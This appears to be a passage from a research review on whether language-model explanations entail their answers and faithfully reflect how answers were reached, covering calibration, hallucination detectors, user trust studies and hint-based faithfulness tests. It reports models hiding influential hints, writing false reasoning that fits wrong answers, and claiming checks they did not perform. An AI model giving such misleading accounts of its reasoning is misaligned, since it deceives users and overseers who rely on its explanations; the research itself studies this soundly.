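| text-davinci-002, SYNTH, answer first | 201 of 241 (83%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 201 of 208 (97%) | 3 of 42 (7%) |

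Two of the published match rates for factuality do not correspond to a whole number of outputs, so the table uses the nearest possible count. The table leaves out e-SNLI because its published figures are inconsistent with each other and its three failed explanations are too few to support a conclusion about accuracy.

In every row, answers were right less often when the explanation did not entail them. The 2025 models judged with the answer hidden showed the same tendency. But the chance that an answer not entailed by its explanation was right ranged from 13% to 54%, and much of this variation comes from differences in the models' overall accuracy.

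The HotpotQA sample makes a failed entailment look like stronger evidence of a wrong answer than it would be in ordinary use, because InstructGPT had already got half of the questions wrong without explanations. When it explained first, 19 of its 95 wrong answers had explanations that did not entail them, compared with 3 of its 155 right answers, a rate about ten times as high. If the same rates held on easier questions and InstructGPT answered 90% of them correctly, 1,000 outputs would include about 17 right answers and 20 wrong ones with failed entailments. An answer with a failed entailment would then have a 47% chance of being right. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three right answers with failed entailments, but text-davinci-002 shows the same effect. It was right 86% of the time on SYNTH when it explained first, and more than half of its answers with failed entailments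 were right.

A model can give a right answer with a bad explanation. In the SYNTH passage about farmers, Angela helps Jessica, and both Jessica and Tiffany are farmers. A model could write "Tiffany is a farmer and Angela helps Jessica" and answer "Angela". The answer is right and both statements are true, but they don't entail the answer because one is about Tiffany and the other is about Jessica. The model may have chosen Angela by luck, or it may have found the right chain and then copied the wrong farmer.

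Newer evidence from grade-school mathematics shows that models can reach right answers with invalid reasoning. On the hardest problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6% of right answers came with invalid reasoning traces. More than half of those traces passed every syntax and arithmetic check and failed only because they got the relations between quantities in the problem wrong. Some models in the study were trained on traces with a tenth of the words in certain sentences shuffled. They were nearly as accurate as the model trained on clean traces, but none of their own traces were valid, so invalidity could not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

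An explanation that entails its answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. On HotpotQA, 62% of InstructGPT's explanation-first answers were right. Discarding every answer that its explanation did not entail would raise this to 67% of the remaining answers, but would also remove three right answers and leave 76 wrong ones.

When an explanation fails to entail its answer, a reader may still recover the right answer from it. The Atzerodt explanation supports "Andrew Johnson", so a reader can take that answer instead. Taking the answer the explanation supports would also have corrected Claude Sonnet 4's errors on the Novel Operator Test, where the steps were all correct. But the explanation about Tiffany and Angela supports no answer. In some models that reason about images, when the answer and the trace disagreed, the answer was right more often, so following the trace would have lowered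 accuracy.

### Why factuality is usually the better signal

Ye and Durrett compared how often an explanation's factuality and its entailment of the answer each matched whether the answer was right. On HotpotQA, with the explanation written before the answer, factuality matched correctness 80.0% of the time. Entailment matched it 68.4% of the time, not much better than the 62.0% from assuming every answer was right.

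Factuality is a better sign than entailment that an answer is right, because models tend to write explanations that fit their answers, including wrong ones. When an explanation entails a wrong answer, it usually contains a false statement. Of InstructGPT's 95 wrong answers on HotpotQA, 48 had nonfactual explanations, while only 19 had explanations that did not entail the answer. The difference is even larger on SYNTH when the model answers before explaining. Nearly every explanation in that format entailed its answer, so entailment did little to identify right answers, but 93% of the answers with factual explanations were right.

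When Ye and Durrett swapped the two sentences in the SYNTH explanations, nearly all the explanations entailed their answers, and an explanation's factuality matched its answer's correctness between 94.8% and 98.4% of the time. Factuality is such a good signal in that format only because the explanations entail their answers, since two true sentences about the wrong people are no reason to believe an answer. The published figures do not quite fit the rule that an answer must be right if its explanation is factual and entails it. With the swapped sentences and the explanation first, all of text-davinci-002's explanations entailed their answers and 199 were factual, but only 188 answers were right.

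OPT was an exception when it explained first on SYNTH. Factuality matched correctness only 45.6% of the time, while entailment matched it 58.8%. OPT's explanations were often true but irrelevant. Of its 193 factual explanations, at least 75 did not entail the answer. A factuality check accepts all 193, although 127 of them came with wrong answers. Entailment did better mainly because it rejected more outputs from a model that was usually wrong. OPT answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer wrong would have been more accurate than either check. OPT's figures also contain the contradiction described earlier, so they should be read with extra caution.

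InstructGPT was a milder exception in the same format, for the same reason. Its match rates were 66.5% for factuality and 68.8% for entailment.

### Calibrating answers with a factuality score

If bad explanations tend to come with wrong answers, a system could use the explanations to adjust its confidence, reject an answer or choose a different one. Ye and Durrett tried this with InstructGPT on all three datasets. Their methods use the explanation's factuality and do not check whether it entails the answer.

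SYNTH allowed the simplest method. The model answered first, and a program went through its five most probable answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. (The starting figure is GPT-3's in the paper's table of explanation quality, where InstructGPT has 54.8%.) The method works only if nearly all the explanations entail their answers, as they did when the model answered first. It would have worked less well with the explanation first, where only 67% of the answers with factual explanations were right.

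The other datasets have no exact test of factuality, so Ye and Durrett approximated it by counting shared words. For HotpotQA, they scored each sentence E of the explanation against the paragraphs P in the prompt:

V(E) = the largest value, over all P, of (words of E that also appear in P) / (words in E)

The score for the whole explanation is that of its lowest-scoring sentence, since one false sentence is enough to make an explanation false.

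The output about the single "Crestfallen" shows how rough this score is, since a harmless change of wording lowers it nearly as much as a false nationality. InstructGPT wrote "Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer", which scores 0.8 because the paragraph about Yemchuk contains four of the five words. With "Ukrainian" in place of "Croatian", it would score 1. The explanation's other sentence, "Crestfallen's artwork is done by Yelena Yemchuk", is true but scores about 0.86 because the passage doesn't contain "done".

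The score also does not depend on the answer. The Atzerodt explanation would get the same score whether the model had answered "Atzerodt" or "Johnson", so the method could not detect that the explanation contradicted the answer.

To combine the score with the model's own confidence, Ye and Durrett trained a small calibrator:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each NLI label, or to its one answer in question answering, and v is the overlap score. Training on labelled examples sets the weights W and b. Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

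On e-SNLI, the score v was the share of the explanation's words that also appeared in the premise. With 128 labelled examples, 32 of them with explanations, the calibrator raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. A calibrator that used only the label probabilities reached 65.4%, so v added 3.1 of the 9.1 points. With only 32 labelled examples, v added nothing.

Even those 3.1 points may have little to do with factuality. In the formula, v has a fixed weight for each label, regardless of which label the model chose. A high overlap can therefore push the result towards "entailment", for example, but it can't favor the model's choice across all labels. If explanations for some labels quote more of the premise than others, the calibrator can use that pattern whether or not the explanations are true. Ye and Durrett write that e-SNLI explanations "do not really involve a concept of factuality".

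On HotpotQA, the calibrator re-ranked the answers by confidence without changing them, which is useful when a system may decline to answer the questions it is least sure of. Ye and Durrett plotted accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered, and measured the area under the curve. When InstructGPT explained first, the area rose from 64.4 to 68.8 with 64 labelled questions. Its average accuracy in that setting was 58.2%, so a random order would give an area of about 58 and a perfect order about 90. The overlap score therefore moved the ranking from about a fifth of the way between random and perfect to about a third. When the model answered first, the area rose from 58.4 to 62.6.

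An earlier method from Durrett's group did use entailment, though not between an explanation and its answer. Chen, Choi and Durrett, in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (2021), had an NLI model estimate whether the source text entailed the answer, and combined this with the question answering model's own confidence:

y = logistic(w₁p_QA + w₂p_NLI)

Fitting the two weights took only 100 examples, but training the NLI model took far more data. Ye and Durrett wanted a method that worked with few examples, so they measured word overlap instead. They describe it as a weak signal and expect that strong entailment models could replace it.

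### Detecting errors in reasoning models

Newer models write long reasoning traces, which give a detector more to work with. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, built a detector called RACE that includes a measure of how well the reasoning supports the answer. For each question, the model under test writes one main output and five more with some randomness. A smaller model condenses each trace to its essential steps. RACE then adds four scores, with higher totals meaning that the main answer is more likely to be wrong:

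- how strongly the other traces contradict the steps of the main one
- how much the sampled answers differ in meaning
- how uncertain a model is about the sampled answers after reading the main trace
- what share of the names and other entities in the main trace disappear when it is condensed

The third score, called reasoning-answer alignment, is the closest to a test of entailment. If C is the condensed main trace, Q the question and A₁ to A_N the sampled answers, it is

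S = (1/N) × the sum of H(Aᵢ | Q, C)

H is the average uncertainty per word or piece of a word. Unlike Ye and Durrett's test, this score compares the trace with all the sampled answers, including ones from different traces.

Wang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well RACE separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so random scoring gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. On HotpotQA, RACE's AUROC was between 76.7 and 81.0 for seven reasoning models, 1.3 to 3.8 points above the best competing method.

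Little of this came from alignment. In tests on five of the models, alignment alone scored 67 to 69, and RACE's score dropped by less than one point without it. Contradiction between traces alone scored 75 to 80, and RACE's score dropped by two to three points without it. When Wang and colleagues tuned the weights of the four scores, alignment got the largest weight or tied for it in all four cases. But the scores are on different scales, so a large weight may only make up for a small range of values.

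Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on summaries of traces and kept only the summaries from which another model could reach the original answer. A summary may therefore support its answer better than the full trace did, so the condensing step may also hide failures of entailment.

One of their HotpotQA examples shows why entailment is such weak evidence here of whether an answer is right. The question asks in which city a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. In three of four outputs, the model answered New York, but it identified the company as Smith Barney in one trace, Smith & Nance in another and part of Ogilvy in the third. Each of these traces supports its answer, so a reader who saw only one would find nothing wrong with the logic, but the model was evidently inventing the company.

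Comparing traces does not always help show whether an answer is right. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) measured how consistently a model ranks its own candidate solutions. On HotpotQA, the measure added little, apparently because the solutions were too similar. For Claude, a measure of disagreement between sampled answers scored 0.839, while a combination that included ranking consistency scored 0.742.

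A model's confidence in its final answer, which Ye and Durrett's calibrators relied on, may also be a poor guide once the model has written a long trace. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) combined six signals to identify right answers. The probability of the answer's words got a negative weight for all four reasoning models and a positive one for three of the four models without reasoning. A negative weight doesn't prove that confident answers are wrong more often, since the other signals may already account for what confidence adds. But a negative weight makes sense if the trace has settled the answer before the model states it. High confidence then mainly shows that the answer follows from the trace, and the model can be just as confident when the trace is wrong.

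Another approach tests whether the model would reach the same answer again from the same beginning. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut reasoning traces off partway and had the model write the rest again. Traces with right answers led back to the same answer more often than traces with wrong ones. In most of their mathematics and science tests, this consistency predicted correctness better than the alternatives they tried. The method doesn't require judging whether an explanation entails its answer.

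### What readers do with explanations

Most people who read a model's explanation have no detector and must judge for themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard yes-or-no and two-choice questions, along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both, and some with neither.

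*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a smaller study that used difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some science but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. They saw DeepSeek R1's answer, either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. Again, half the answers were wrong.

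The table gives the percentage of right and wrong answers that people accepted.

| Study and what people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
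| Palod and colleagues, case for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Palod and colleagues, reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Palod and colleagues, summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Palod and colleagues, case for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study.

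In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Presenting arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

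Readers may accept a wrong answer even when its explanation doesn't entail it. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. The contradictions may have made people more skeptical, but the three questions may also have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

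Readers find missing steps harder to spot than contradictions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted errors into explanations of moral judgements about images and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction, 39.4% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of sound ones. Missing steps lowered agreement with the judgement from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale, while contradictions lowered it to 3.52. If question answering is similar, readers would catch a contradiction like the one in the Atzerodt example more often than a failure to connect the facts to the answer.

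False explanations that entail false answers are more dangerous than ones that don't, because a reader who checks the logic finds nothing wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,192 people. They rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after feedback from an AI system. When the system wrongly called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points. Adding a GPT-3 explanation raised belief by a further 0.32 points.

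Some of the deceptive explanations in Danry and colleagues' study did not logically support the system's verdict. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with these than with logically valid ones, about as much as adding an explanation had raised it. (One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the coefficient is negative.) So readers responded to whether the explanation supported the verdict, but this protects them only when a deceptive explanation is logically invalid. For true headlines that the system called false, the study found no significant effect of validity.

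One of their trivia items shows how hard it is to judge an explanation without outside knowledge. They treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labeled as deceptive an explanation that said it was false because the box is bright orange. But flight recorders are bright orange. Their "honest" explanation, that the box has matte black paint, is false, yet it fully supports the incorrect verdict that the statement is true.

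Readers can catch such explanations if they have the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% without an explanation and from 82.8% to 76.9% with one. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked may already have been more careful.

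In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the two evidence documents behind an AI system's verdict on a claim one click away on the same screen. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not the verdict was right. They used it less when they also had an explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, explanations did not increase people's reliance on wrong verdicts. This differs from Kim and colleagues' result, possibly because the evidence was so easy to reach.

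## Whether an entailing explanation shows how the answer was reached

An explanation can entail its answer without accurately showing how the answer was reached, as with the program that picked a name at random and then looked for sentences to fit it.

When a language model answers before it explains, its written explanation cannot have produced the answer. Yet on SYNTH, explanations written after the answer entailed it up to 96.4% of the time.

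The explanations may still have been faithful, since a model might find the two relevant sentences internally, answer, and then write out the same two sentences. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) uses the term "post-hoc" for reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion is already established. Reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not it is post-hoc. To tell which explanations are faithful, researchers need independent knowledge of what caused the answer.

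### Answers changed by a hint

Researchers can learn what caused a model's answer by planting a cause themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks, with a cue in the prompt that favoured one option. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. The models wrote their reasoning before answering.

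When the planted feature favoured wrong options, average accuracy across the 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options and did not mention the feature that had changed their answers. Without worked examples, a model could be more likely to follow the planted feature when it reasoned first than when it answered directly.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the method with a simplified example. A model has to say whether 3! (1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6. It multiplies the numbers and answers 6. When the user suggests 3, it writes "3! = 3" and answers 3. The second explanation is false, but it entails the answer. It leaves out the user's suggestion, which changed the model's answer.

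Later studies of reasoning models counted how often a trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. It tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses, so people who see only the response usually won't learn about the hint. The measured rates also depend on the method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 outputs gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

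Does leaving out a hint make an explanation unfaithful? Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it may only make the explanation incomplete. They tested three small models on three sets of multi-hop questions. By the hint test, at least 80% of explanations were unfaithful for every model, dataset and kind of hint. Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to those explanations:

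- They replaced the explanation with "..." and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the explanation had mattered. This happened for up to 60% of explanations, depending on the model and the hint.
- They trained the model to forget one reasoning step and checked whether it now answered differently without an explanation. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that mattered.

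Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that the explanations that left out the hint were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But repeated sampling raises the figure for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If a model mentions it 13% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user who gets one explanation from that model still has an 87% chance of seeing no mention of the hint. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option.

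Parcalabescu and Frank raise a related objection, that a model cannot be expected to mention a feature it does not recognise. Even if this excuses the omission, it does not make the explanation a better guide to what caused the answer. Calling the explanation incomplete does not make it a better guide either.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Similar explanations appear without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. Gemini answered no in 198 of 200 tries. In one of these, it explained that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere.

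Gemini should have answered yes, for the same reason, when asked the reverse question of whether the salt flat is south of the river. It answered no in 126 of 200 tries. One explanation was that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in any practical sense. Each explanation supports its own answer, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that Gemini would also say no to the opposite question.

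Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 pairs of opposite questions to 15 models, ten times per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on questions of that type.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this leaning.

The highest rate was 13.49%, for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had the lowest, 0.04%, which was only two pairs.

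Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case both explanations could be honest. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models cited the same facts both times and changed only the argument. A model could still have sincerely applied a different standard each time, but neither explanation would show that the order of the two places had changed the model's conclusion.

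### Reading the answer before the explanation

Another approach is to look for signs of the answer inside the model before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four yes-or-no tasks. They used probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

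To build a probe, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the explanation began. They averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. The more closely the activations for a new question align with w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". AUC is the same measure as AUROC, but on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows how well the probe separates the two answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

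Cox and colleagues also took questions that the models had answered correctly and either removed the explanation or replaced it with a similar one that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed, explanation removed (%) | Answers changed, explanation replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
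| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The probes' AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, so the final answer was usually predictable before the explanation began. But a predictable answer could still change. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, a misleading explanation changed more than half of the answers.

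Logical deduction is the task most like SYNTH. For instance, the models had to decide whether a black book is leftmost, given that a blue book is to the right of an orange one, which is to the right of the black one. The probes did worst on this task. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models computed these answers while writing the explanation, which fits the finding that some models became much more accurate when they explained first. But removing the explanation rarely changed a correct answer. The models may have worked out some answers only as they gave them, with or without an explanation first.

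Cox and colleagues steered the models to test whether the direction w affects answers. They added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, pushing the model towards "yes" or "no". This often flipped the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size.

Some of the explanations for flipped answers contained invented facts. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In other cases, the facts were right but did not support the answer. A steered model was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, repeated this, and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

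GPT-5-mini judged whether each explanation in a random sample of 200 supported the answer the researchers had steered the model towards. It found that 52 (26%) did, while the rest failed to entail the answer.

The steering results can be read in two ways, because Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the answer. In the limes example, steering may have changed the last few words without changing any earlier decision. In the Messi example, steering may have given the model a false belief about Messi, which may then have led to the answer. If so, the explanation described the model's reasoning accurately but left out where the belief came from.

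The one reasoning model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, behaved differently. Its AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. The evidence for early answers therefore comes mainly from small models without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* and the study of opposite questions show that reasoning models can still leave out what influenced them.

An early answer is not a reliable sign of an unfaithful explanation either. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with strong prior beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when those beliefs were weak.

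### Whether a faithful explanation must entail its answer

Even if entailment does not guarantee faithfulness, faithfulness might still require it. Zhao and Daumé argue for at least a weak version of this requirement, in which an explanation that supports an answer and its rival equally cannot be faithful. They conclude that most of the fake-review explanations they scored were unfaithful.

Suppose a model calls one hotel review truthful and another deceptive, and gives positive language as its reason both times. Something must have differed between the two reviews for the model to judge them differently. If positive language fits both verdicts, the explanations omit that difference.

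But the argument shows only that the explanation leaves something out. The positive language may have influenced both verdicts in combination with other features the model did not mention. Zaman and Srivastava draw this distinction between an incomplete account and a false one for hints. Ordinary explanations also leave premises unstated.

A faithful report of bad reasoning also fails to entail the answer that the reasoning produced. The program that misread "plumber" as "baker" gave such a report. Requiring entailment would rule out faithful explanations of the mistakes that users most need to know about.

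An example from Arcuschin and colleagues shows how hard it is to recognise such a report. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude found that n = 1 works. For n = 2, it tried only one set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1.

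One failed attempt does not entail that there are no solutions. Arcuschin and colleagues call this inference an unfaithful shortcut, and Claude recognised it as invalid when they asked about it in a separate conversation. That shows Claude could detect the error, but not how it had reached the answer. The explanation would read the same whether Claude had generalised from one failure or had recalled or guessed the answer. In the first case, the steps were an honest account of its reasoning and only the claim of careful examination was false. In the second, the steps had little to do with how it reached the answer.

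A slip in writing the answer is a weaker objection to the requirement. On the Novel Operator Test, Claude Sonnet 4 may have calculated "True" correctly and then written "False" by mistake. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a model gave the same reasoning for two opposite questions but did not reverse its answer. In such cases, the steps could be a perfect record of the calculation, but they would still not show what led to the answer, because they would omit the slip that changed it.

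If an explanation does not entail the model's answer, the model did not reach that answer by reasoning correctly from the stated reasons alone. It may have used an unstated premise, reasoned badly, made a slip at the end or used a different process altogether. Only the last possibility clearly makes the explanation a false account of how the model reached its answer.

Some definitions of faithfulness settle the issue in advance. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts two kinds of unfaithfulness, post-hoc reasoning and breaks in the logic of a trace, so a trace that does not connect to its answer is unfaithful by definition. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. The program that mistook a plumber for a baker does well by that definition, since an observer can predict that it will make the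 same mistake again.

### Testing entailment and influence together

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) checked both whether a model's reasoning matches its answer and whether the reasoning has any effect. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on a benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven tasks.

They define the stance of a piece of text as the answer it supports, chosen from a fixed set such as the options of a multiple-choice question. An output is stance-consistent if its reasoning, its explanation (if there is one) and its answer all have the same stance. The stance may change if the later text identifies what was wrong with the earlier text. OpenAI's o3 extracted the stances, which closely matched human annotations (F1 of 0.952).

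To test for influence, Han and colleagues ran each model twice. The first run was ordinary. In the second, they inserted flawed reasoning for a wrong answer at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue. They used only cases where the inserted reasoning had a different stance from the model's own reasoning in the first run. A model counted as faithful on a problem if:

- the first output was stance-consistent,
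- the second output was stance-consistent, including the inserted text, and
- the stance of the model's reasoning or of its answer changed between the runs.

By this measure, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful most often (73.3%) and Magistral-Small least often (26.1%), just below gpt-oss-120b (27.5%). The models were faithful least often on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and most often on legal decisions (70.2%). The two tasks closest to question answering from a passage and NLI fell in between, with averages of 51.7% on questions about biomedical text and 58.3% on deciding whether a statement holds given some premises.

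Han and colleagues found that most unfaithfulness came from stance inconsistency, and less from reasoning that had no influence. The inconsistency occurred mostly in the second run, after the researchers had inserted the flawed reasoning, so the result does not mean that about half of reasoning traces fail to support their answers. Inconsistency was comparatively rare in ordinary outputs, as it was in the English traces that Ovalle and colleagues tested with the answer hidden.

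The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often failed at the point where the inserted text ended and their own text began. An output that ignores a planted mistake, reasons soundly and gives the right answer is inconsistent by this measure, because the model never said what was wrong with the planted text. This is true even if everything the model itself wrote entails the answer. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models more often failed later, between their own new reasoning and their explanation or answer, which is much closer to what Ye and Durrett mean by inconsistency.

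Under the third condition, the published formula counts a model as unfaithful if it points out the planted mistake and returns to its original view, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed stance between the runs. This is odd, since the model has said exactly why it rejected the inserted reasoning.

Stance is also looser than entailment, because a trace can have a stance just by stating an answer at the end. The measure can therefore fail to detect traces that contain no real argument.

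Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model with different training, which is fairer than the ranking of models. Adding reinforcement learning after training on written examples lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B, from the research institute AI2. This agrees with some evidence that rewarding only the final answer weakens the link between the answer and the reasoning. Across models and tasks, faithfulness had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09) after the researchers controlled for differences between models and between tasks.

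### Tests that compare only outputs

According to Parcalabescu and Frank, most tests of faithfulness actually measure self-consistency, meaning that a model's answers and explanations fit together when researchers alter the input or the explanation. The hint test and the test that replaces an explanation with dots both work this way, and neither measures the processing that produced the answer. The later RFEval by Han and colleagues does not either, and they describe their measure as a behavioural stand-in for faithfulness.

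Parcalabescu and Frank compared eight of the tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and found that the tests disagreed. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% on the hint test to 65% on a test that inserts words into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions them.

GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, shows how a test can mislead. On e-SNLI, all of its explanations passed the hint test and none passed the test with dots, whatever the explanations said. This happened because GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers altered something. It passed the hint test because the hints had almost no effect on its answers that an explanation could leave out, and it failed the test with dots because its answers hardly depended on its explanations.

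Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure that comes closer to the model's processing. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version 0.13, so the two patterns had little in common in either model. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* applied this idea on a larger scale and trained models to make the patterns more similar, without lowering their accuracy.

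Even a perfect score would not establish faithfulness, because a model could rely on the same words for its answer and its explanation but use them differently. Parcalabescu and Frank describe their measure as one of self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also point out that a model could use the same parameters and still give contradictory outputs. If so, whether self-consistency is even necessary depends on how closely an explanation must match the processing behind the answer, which they leave open.
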